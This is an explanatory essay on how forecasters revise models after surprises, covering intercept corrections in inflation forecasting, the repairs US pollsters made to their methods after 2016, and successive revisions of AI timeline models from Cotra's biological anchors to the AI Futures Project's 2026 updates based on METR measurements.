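| Same model plus its last error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Repeat the latest figure | 1.33 | 1.33 |

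Both methods do better after the shift because they start from the current level of inflation, though neither explains why it rose. In Clements and Hendry's theory, this is how a forecasting method that ignores causes can beat a model that described them correctly until the break.

When nothing has changed, the intercept correction doubles the average squared error, because all the noise in the last observation goes into the next forecast. Using the average of the last four errors would cut that increase to a quarter, but it would also remove only a quarter of the bias in the first forecast after a shift. In this example, correcting every year is more accurate than never correcting only if the model is off by 1.5 points in more than about 44% of years.

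A correction can also stop being useful. Rossi shows that the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters underpredicted American inflation between 1970 and 1980, then overpredicted it for two decades. A forecaster who had learned in the 1970s to raise every forecast would have made the later errors worse.

### Corrections in practice

Economists used such corrections long before they had a theory of why they worked. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that some economists called them "con adjustments". Hendry once challenged a Federal Reserve forecaster to explain why he needed the corrections if his model was good. Hendry changed his mind after advising a British parliamentary committee on forecasting in 1991.

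In 1990, Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, measured how much forecasters' adjustments improved their models' forecasts. Four forecasting groups gave him their published forecasts and the ones their models had produced before anyone adjusted them. The model forecasts already included a fixed-rule correction for recent errors, so McNees was measuring what judgement added beyond that correction.

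Judgement improved 62% of the 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. It did best where forecasters had fresher data than their models, improving 90% of forecasts of short-term interest rates. It made most import forecasts worse, and forecasters did not yet have reliable import figures when they adjusted them.

McNees also compared each adjustment with the error it should have removed.

| Adjustment | Share of forecasts | Effect on accuracy |
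|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | 46% | Better |
| Right direction, somewhat too large | 17% | Better |
| Right direction, more than twice the size needed | 11% | Worse |
| Wrong direction | 26% | Worse |

The adjustments generally helped, but they were too large slightly more often than too small. Two of the four groups accounted for most of the overadjustment. The data cover only about three years, so they can't show how these forecasters would have coped with a large structural break. By contrast, most of the tournament forecasters in Tetlock's project would have been more accurate if they had made larger adjustments.

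### A new trend from one or two readings

Castle and colleagues propose using large forecast errors to choose how to revise a model. After one large error, the forecaster treats the reading as an outlier and leaves the model unchanged. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a step change, a new linear trend or a new trend that flattens over time accounts for both errors.

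They model the flattening trend with a logarithmic curve, whose extra rise after two periods is about 1.6 times the extra rise after one. In the yearly series, where the reading of 5.9 was 0.9 above the forecast, this curve gives 7.4 for year 6. A step would give 6.9 and a straight bend 7.8.

They tested the new trends on simulated series with 80 past observations. When the change in growth was at least twice the standard deviation of the noise, a straight new trend estimated from a single observation gave better forecasts than the alternatives, including a step. For smaller changes, it needed two observations. When there had been no change, fitting a new trend made forecasts worse, especially after one observation, though the researchers describe the loss as small. The simulated series contained either a change of trend or no change, but Castle and colleagues acknowledge that a new trend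 fitted to an outlier or a step could make forecasts worse, so they usually wait for a second error.

They then applied the procedure to British consumer prices, using a model that contained only trends, with no energy prices, wages or interest rates. The procedure detected four changes of trend between 2021 and 2023. After the April 2022 change, the model forecast prices up to September 2023 with a typical error of about 0.5%, and the forecasts showed inflation peaking and then falling.

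This is impressive for a model with no economics in it, but the researchers ran the test when they already knew how inflation had turned out. The logarithmic curve flattens by construction, and annual inflation falls automatically once the months of fastest price rises are more than a year old. The procedure also did not prevent the first bad forecast after each change, and the trend it selected in late 2021 failed within six months. But its forecasts recovered quickly, while those from the same model without new trends remained inaccurate.

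### Pollsters' repairs since 2016

American election polls are a useful field test because pollsters make revisions between elections and the next vote shows how well those revisions worked. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) appointed a task force to assess the polls for each of the last three presidential elections. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, calculated comparable figures for polls from the last two weeks of each campaign, in percentage points on the margin between the two main candidates. A positive lean means that polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

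| Election | National polls: average error | National polls: lean | State polls: average error | State polls: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 | 5.7 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 | 4.8 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +2.6 |

In 2016, forecasters who used the polls gave Hillary Clinton a 71% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump, according to AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report*. The national polls were close to the result, but the state polls were not, partly because many voters decided late. Salon (2017), citing AAPOR's findings, reported that 13% of Wisconsin voters decided in the last week and favoured Trump by 30 points. That moved the margin by about four points compared with an even split among those voters. Pollsters could do little about this except keep polling until the end.

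The other main reason was easier to fix. Graduates are more likely than other people to answer polls, and in 2016 they were also more likely to support Clinton. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. Suppose graduates favour the Democrat by 10 points and everyone else favours the Republican by 8. If half the respondents are graduates but only 40% of voters are, the Democrat leads by 1 point in the raw poll. After weighting by education, the Republican leads by 0.8 points.

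State polls were about half as likely as national polls to weight by education, according to Pew Research Center. Andrew Smith, who directed the University of New Hampshire's polls, told PolitiFact that education "had never been an issue" before. When he added it to the weights after the election, his error disappeared. But he was testing the new variable on the same election that had led him to add it, so the real test was the election four years later.

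By 2020, education weighting was standard. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found it in 92% of the state polls that disclosed their weighting. The national polls nevertheless had their largest error in 40 years. The average error of state polls fell, as one would expect if education weighting had helped, but these polls leaned further towards the Democrats than in 2016.

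Clinton and colleagues ruled out late deciders as the cause this time. They also found no sign that Trump's supporters had lied to pollsters, since polls leaned further towards the Democrats in races for senator and governor than in the presidential race. They concluded that part of the error came from which people refused to answer, though they could not identify the exact cause without knowing how those people voted.

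Weighting assumes that within each group, people who answer polls vote like those who don't. Adding education to the weights keeps this core assumption but applies it to narrower groups. If Republicans who distrust polls are also the most loyal to Trump, a poll can have the right share of Republicans and still underestimate his vote. Clinton and colleagues thought this was plausible, and found that weighting by how people had voted in 2016 would not have fully corrected the error.

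Many pollsters nevertheless weighted their polls by past vote in 2024. Most people vote for the same party again, so past vote has a much larger coefficient than education. If 95% of 2020 voters stick with their party, a sample with 55% Biden voters and 45% Trump voters shows a Democratic lead of 9 points. Weighting that sample to a 2020 result of 52% to 48% cuts the lead to 3.6 points.

Pasek and colleagues tried this on respondents' data that pollsters had shared with them. The average lean towards the Democrats was 8.6 points before weighting, 5.5 after weighting by demographic groups, and 3.4 after adding the 2020 vote, although the last figure comes from fewer samples. The benefit was less clear in published polls. In a preliminary analysis reported in Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, pollsters who relied on past votes had smaller errors,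 but the task force found inconsistent effects, and some firms did as well without using past votes. The improvement in 2024 is therefore weak evidence for this revision.

Pollsters can't use past votes to account for people who had not voted before. In the same example, suppose new voters make up 15% of the electorate and favour the Republican by 10 points. The true Democratic lead is 1.6 points, but a poll that counts new voters as only 5% of the electorate shows a lead of 2.9 points. Pasek and colleagues found a similar error in the 2024 polls, which underestimated how many people who had sat out 2020 would vote. These people leaned Republican. Turnout also rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden, while most pollsters had assumed an electorate like that of 2020.

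A forecaster could have ignored all these explanations and subtracted the average lean at the previous presidential election from the current polls. By the task force's figures for state polls, this intercept correction would have made the lean larger in each election from 2004 to 2016, raising its average size from about 1.6 points to 2.8. In 2020 and 2024 it would have cut the average from 3.3 points to about 1. Over all six elections, the lean averages 2.2 points in size with or without the correction.

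The correction would have made polls for the 2022 midterms much less accurate. Across all types of contest, polls leaned 4.6 points towards the Democrats in 2020 but 0.6 points towards the Republicans in 2022, so subtracting the 2020 lean would have increased the error from 0.6 to 5.2 points. To know when to apply the correction, a forecaster needs some idea of the cause. Trump was the Republican candidate in all three presidential elections with a Democratic lean, but Pasek and colleagues say it is unclear whether the problem will persist without him.

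The 2025 elections don't settle which kind of revision makes the next forecast more accurate. *How Did Political Polls Do in 2025?* (The Democratic Strategist, 2025) quotes an analysis that found polls underestimated Democrats in New Jersey and Virginia but overestimated Zohran Mamdani's winning margin in New York City.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who can't tell which revision is right can average the forecasts from each. In the inflation example, averaging the old model's forecast with the no-change forecast gives a squared error of 1.08 when there has been no shift, slightly above the old model's 1.00. After the shift, the error is 1.65, compared with 3.25 for the old model. The average isn't the best method in either situation, but it avoids most of the added error from choosing the wrong forecast.

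Averaging also helps in the yearly series. If the year 5 reading was equally likely to reflect a step or a bend, the forecast for year 6 is 6.9 for a step and 7.8 for a bend. Choosing the wrong one adds 0.81 to the squared error, and this happens half the time, so picking one adds about 0.41 on average. The midpoint, 7.35, adds 0.20 in either case. Castle and colleagues similarly suggest averaging the straight and flattening trends when the shape of a break is uncertain. McNees found that forecasters often adjusted too strongly, which also supports averaging, because halving an adjustment gives the midpoint between the model's forecast and the forecaster's.

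Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. Suppose ten polls each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and all lean 2.6 points towards the Democrat. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 points but leaves the lean at 2.6. The average looks precise, but its lean is almost three times its standard deviation.

This risk grows when forecasters make the same revision. Pasek and colleagues found that the typical spread between polls in the same battleground state fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. They found no evidence that pollsters had adjusted their results to match one another, and thought the most likely reason was that more pollsters used similar samples and weights. This kind of agreement is weak evidence about the errors that polls share.

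Choosing the weights is also difficult. Equal weights give a poor model as much influence as a good one, while estimating the weights from past performance adds an estimation error like that for b. After a break, weights based on marginal likelihood can stay mostly on a model that has just stopped working, because of its long record of success. Among the forecasts of business investment that McNees compared, those from one statistical model were the most accurate in the early 1980s and the least accurate later in the decade. Giving recent errors more weight would help the average adapt, but would also make it respond more to noise.

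An average can also be a bad basis for a decision. On the original scale of the yearly series, the step forecast for year 6 is 119 times the starting value, the bend forecast is 223 times, and their midpoint is about 163 times. Someone who builds capacity for the midpoint will have far too little if the trend has bent and far too much if it has not, so they need to see both forecasts as well as the average.

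## How have models of AI timelines been revised?

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability is usually called a timeline. Several groups derive theirs from published models whose parameters anyone can change, so readers can follow the revisions about as closely as those of economists. The main difference is that, as of 2026, the predicted event has not happened, so nobody can score the forecasts against it. Forecasters instead revise their models when an intermediate measurement surprises them, a critic finds a mistake, or they think of a better way to build the model.

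### From brains to feedback

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, then estimated when a developer could afford it.

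She based the training requirement on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, which gives a low estimate. All the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution gives a high one, about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between these, for neural networks roughly comparable to a brain that need different amounts of training data. She then projected three trends and multiplied them:

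affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. The forecast is the year when the amount of effective compute that is affordable exceeds the amount required. Her median was 2050.

Later reviewers attributed much of this date's lateness to an underestimate of how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Suppose spending doubles every two years, operations per dollar double every two and a half, and developers need ten billion times more effective compute than they have. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the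 wait is 27 years. If they halve it every eight months, the wait is 14 years.

Correcting the halving time re-estimates a parameter and leaves Cotra's equation the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, had objected in 2021 to the equation itself. He argued that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI systems that the amounts they used are no help in predicting how much AI will need. If he was right, better data on algorithms would make the forecast earlier but no more trustworthy. Faster progress than Cotra expected doesn't settle whether he was right, because it could mean either that a sound model had one bad parameter or that the model was unsound.

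In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had partly changed the milestone, because she now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. That creates a feedback loop her original model lacked, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built this feedback into a model he published in 2023. He kept the idea of a training requirement but assumed that AI would take over research tasks gradually. In his central case, AI able to do all of the economy's cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At the slower growth rate in the example above, that increase would take about 11 years. In Davidson's model it takes about three, because AI does a growing share of the research and investment also rises.

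Davidson's model changed the structure of Cotra's by making the growth of effective compute depend on how capable AI already is. It gave a date of 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. With newer data, the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s, so re-estimating the model has moved its date by about another ten years. The gap between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because Davidson also used different inputs and a somewhat different milestone.

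### Five years later without a surprise

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its forecasting models used a different quantity from Cotra's and Davidson's. One model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. The AI Futures Project estimated when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

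This restructuring helped because METR could measure each new model's time horizon, whereas nobody could measure how close AI was to the computation of a brain. But the forecasters had to decide what shape the trend would take, and they gave a lot of probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, published a long critique of these models. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

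10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 10 × T, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, regardless of how long a task AI can do today. Suppose T is 5 months and a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |

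Assuming that today's AI is sixty times worse than it is delays the forecast by more than two years with an exponential curve, but by only seven months with a superexponential one. The superexponential forecast therefore hardly depends on the measurement of current AI ability that was supposed to anchor it. titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that the assumed speed-up from AI assistants gave implausible results when applied to earlier years.

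The project replaced its models in December 2025. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than before. With each parameter set to its median, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years. That shift divides as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
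| New parameter estimates | About 1 year later | Re-estimation |
| Weaker effects of early automation, including a corrected bug | About 2 years later | Mostly restructuring |
| New projections of inputs such as computation | About 1 year later | Re-estimation |
| Computation for experiments added as an input | About 1 year later | Restructuring |

The last row changes the model's structure, although it looks like an added variable and the forecasters might well describe it that way. The old relation between programming labour and research speed does not survive, because adding experiment compute weakens the effect of labour. AI researchers need computers to run their experiments, so twice as many programmers sharing the same chips will not produce twice the results. If research speed is proportional to programming labour, doubling the labour doubles the speed. If it is proportional to the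 square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, doubling the labour raises the speed by only 41%.

Fixing the bug does not count as any kind of revision, because the forecasters had never believed what the faulty code implied. Such a fix can move a published date by years without anyone changing their opinion of AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that improvements to their model changed their forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. They revised mainly because they came to think the old model overstated how much early AI assistants would speed up research, and less because slow progress surprised them. The December 2025 revision therefore differs from most of the cases from economics and politics, where a failed forecast came before the revision.

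titotal's critique probably contributed to that change, but it can't account for all five years. The two years from early automation are closest to what titotal had criticised. Experiment compute and the projections of inputs answer a separate problem, that the old model treated research as if labour were almost all it needed. On the superexponential curve, titotal's main target, the forecasters gave up less. The new model made the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of on the calendar, so a slowdown in chips or spending would now delay it, but the horizon could still grow faster than exponentially. A critic can show that a structure is badly justified without showing which structure should replace it.

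The forecasters' own estimates also never quite matched the model's date. When the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. His adjustment works like an intercept correction, except that he made it before any error had appeared. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published another post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

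### New numbers, then new anchors

The December model forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Three months later, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in coding AI than expected. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80%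 success rate, from three years of work to one.

These are all re-estimations. To see roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes matters, suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

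The faster doubling accounts for most of the difference. The lower requirement shortens the timeline by about nine months if it is applied first, but only six if the doubling time has already changed. Any breakdown of a revision, including the one for December 2025, depends on the order in which the forecaster makes the changes.

The two changes also rest on different evidence. METR measures the doubling time, but no one has measured what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This risks counting the same model twice, since its long horizon already makes the trend steeper. Opus 4.6 justifies a lower requirement as well only if it is more useful than other evidence would suggest for a model with that horizon. The update mentions the commercial success of Anthropic's coding tool, which had reached annualized revenue of $2.5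 billion nine months after its release. That is some support, though revenue also depends on price, marketing and competition.

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call its weaknesses "huge". They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed about how superexponential the trend is, a problem titotal had raised 14 months earlier. They kept the horizon as one way of anchoring the model and added two others, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company.

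Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. If that excess doubles every d months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

d × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The other rows of the table change one number at a time, using figures that the AI Futures Project also discusses.

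| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |

The requirement, which was hard to estimate for the time horizon, now matters much less than today's uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The figure of 1.04 for today's uplift is the low end of a METR study, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

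The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

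Staff at an AI company may well exaggerate how much its product helps them. If they always report twice the true gain, the estimate of today's uplift is too high but the estimated doubling time is still right. The greater problem is that the two surveys are hard to compare. The earlier figure was a median for people selected from among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth could come from asking different people and summarizing their answers differently.

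The revenue method assumes that annualized revenue rises exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied roughly tenfold annual growth. The forecasters assumed only five- to sevenfold, because they expected a slowdown. The method therefore depends a good deal on judgements about things other than AI capability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

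The August revision also changed the model's structure, since the date no longer depended only on the time horizon. The forecasters kept most of the equations after that point and combined the three anchors in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, whereas in April they had changed only parameters and their dates had moved by a year and a half or more. The size of a move is therefore a poor guide to how deeply a forecaster has revised the model.

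All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because a mistake about revenue need not affect the estimate of coding uplift. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and each method relies on the same projection of effective compute, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but might have been biased towards their existing views. They also say Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his parameters for the full one.

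The forecasters made other changes to the model in August. In the new version, the developer had to train a new AI before benefiting from better software, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. The forecasters also removed an approximation that attributed the current rate of progress to humans alone. As AI did more of the work, that assumption would have made the forecasts too early.

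They also clarified what the dates mean. Their supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but they had not thought much about this, and some of them had assumed the opposite. From August, the forecasts were for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

Assuming that nobody slows AI development can change a forecast by years, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and a 67% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development, but also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond 2035. The median is mid-2028 if there is no slowdown. Including the possible slowdown lowers the chance of arrival by mid-2028 to 37.5% and moves the median to the end of 2030.

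The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If companies slow down and 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecasters can correctly say that the condition was not met. This is the first of the defences that Tetlock heard from his experts, though in the forecasters' favour, they stated the condition beforehand. The condition may well matter, because in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

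### November 2026

METR's researchers were at Anthropic when Amodei made that appeal, spending 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR roughly estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

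The doubling is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It also collected informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but it considered these answers very weak evidence.

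The AI Futures Project responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The speed-up was a surprise, because in August the probability of reaching at least 1.7 by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

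Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast also takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If research speed rises with the square root of labour productivity, the same rule used above for experiment compute, staff have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast with the same computers.

The forecasters left the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged. They ran the model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, a re-estimation in the spirit of Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with several simpler extrapolations. The milestone was now a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

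| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research ability keeps growing at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research done by AI keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of ECI keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Existing model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Comparing Kokotajlo's earlier date of mid-2028 with the new date of 2027 understates the change, because the earlier date was for an Automated Coder, which is a less demanding milestone than SAR.

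Filtering the runs is quick and keeps the forecasters from inventing a factor to suit the surprise, but it can mislead them, especially when the surprise is large. The remaining runs are those in which unusual parameter values happened to produce a fast speed-up. If the real cause is something the model leaves out, the filter will still keep the runs that come closest to what happened, and the forecasters will attribute the speed to the wrong parameters. Those runs' forecasts for 2027 would then be wrong even though they match November 2026.

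The forecasters found a hint of this when they added another condition, that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May. This made the forecast later, because the runs that matched only the November figure had typically been accelerating even more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Those runs had the right level of speed-up, but the forecasters had reason to doubt the path they took to it.

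Keeping only runs that match 1.7 also assumes that METR's estimate is correct, but METR was much less certain. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster had given a 70% probability to a true speed-up of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7, and that an estimate of 1.7 is ten times as likely when the truth is 1.7 as when it is 1.2, and twice as likely as when it is 1.4. After the estimate, the probabilities become 29%, 54% and 17%. The forecaster should take the report very seriously but still think the true figure is probably below 1.7. An imprecise measurement should move a forecaster less than a precise one.

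Lifland and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that their conclusions followed if METR was right. They also considered whether different parameters or different equations could explain why their model had failed, but they described this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. So they moved their dates by years before deciding whether the surprise called for a new structure. That is defensible when a decision is urgent, as they believed it was, and filtered runs and simple extrapolations are better than waiting. But the November forecasts still rely on a model that its makers already suspected was wrong in some way they had not identified.

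METR's data have limits too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary research, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show far less ability than such extrapolations imply. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster.

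In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was three decades away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs much more, and better, concrete evidence.

The update also depends on how long AI takes to get from automating AI research to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which METR's report did not test. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would reach this broader ability before 2028. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that they treat this step as one more milestone of the same kind. People with later timelines often think the step will depend on things research alone can't supply, such as data from other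 fields. Evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up should move their date for SAR, but it has little bearing on how long the next step takes.

### Should they have moved earlier?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought they were overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that anyone making a major update because of METR's report must have made a mistake beforehand. He had made only minor changes, because the report matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying and what he had already inferred from the pace of new models.

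A large revision after new evidence does not necessarily mean that the earlier forecast was mistaken. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research has roughly doubled in speed. An independent report would have a 90% chance of finding a doubling if it had happened, and a 20% chance of wrongly finding one if it had not. The forecaster should raise the estimate to 66% if the report finds a doubling and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each result, these two estimates average 30%, so the original forecast already accounted for both possible revisions.

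Mowshowitz is right if the forecaster could already have known which report was coming, and he has a better case on that point. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project had used in August, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic had estimated the overall acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, and it estimated 1.7 times in its document on Haiku 5.5. If AI accounted for 80% of that 1.7-fold acceleration on a logarithmic scale, AI alone was already speeding up progress by about 1.5 times. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

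In April the AI Futures Project also noted that some researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated research sooner than it did and were "doubling down" on those predictions, but it gave their claims little weight. Discounting the claims was sensible, because employees of AI companies have reasons to believe in fast progress and to advertise it. However, a probability below 4% for the figure that METR's findings implied suggests that the discount was too large.

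The Opus 5.5 document had not yet appeared when the project made its August forecast, so the criticism that the project updated late applies mostly to the weeks between that document and METR's report. The project had planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. This schedule is convenient for a complicated model, but it means several months of news can change the forecast all at once. Atanasov's most accurate forecasters, by contrast, revised often and in small steps. If the project had re-run its filter in late September with Anthropic's figure of 1.5, some of November's change would have come earlier, and readers could have seen how much METR's independent confirmation added.

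Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He did not think everyone who had been slow should now go as far as Lifland and colleagues, and he worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

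## How do forecasters interpret a sudden acceleration in AI progress?

AI models' time horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than they did before. A forecaster who expects the faster growth to last will predict automated coding much earlier than one who expects it to end. Both have only a few dozen measurements as evidence, and the newest are the least reliable.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

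METR tests AI models on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find how long each task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses a researcher's estimate if nobody has finished. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to the successes and failures. The probability that a model completes a task of length t is

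1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

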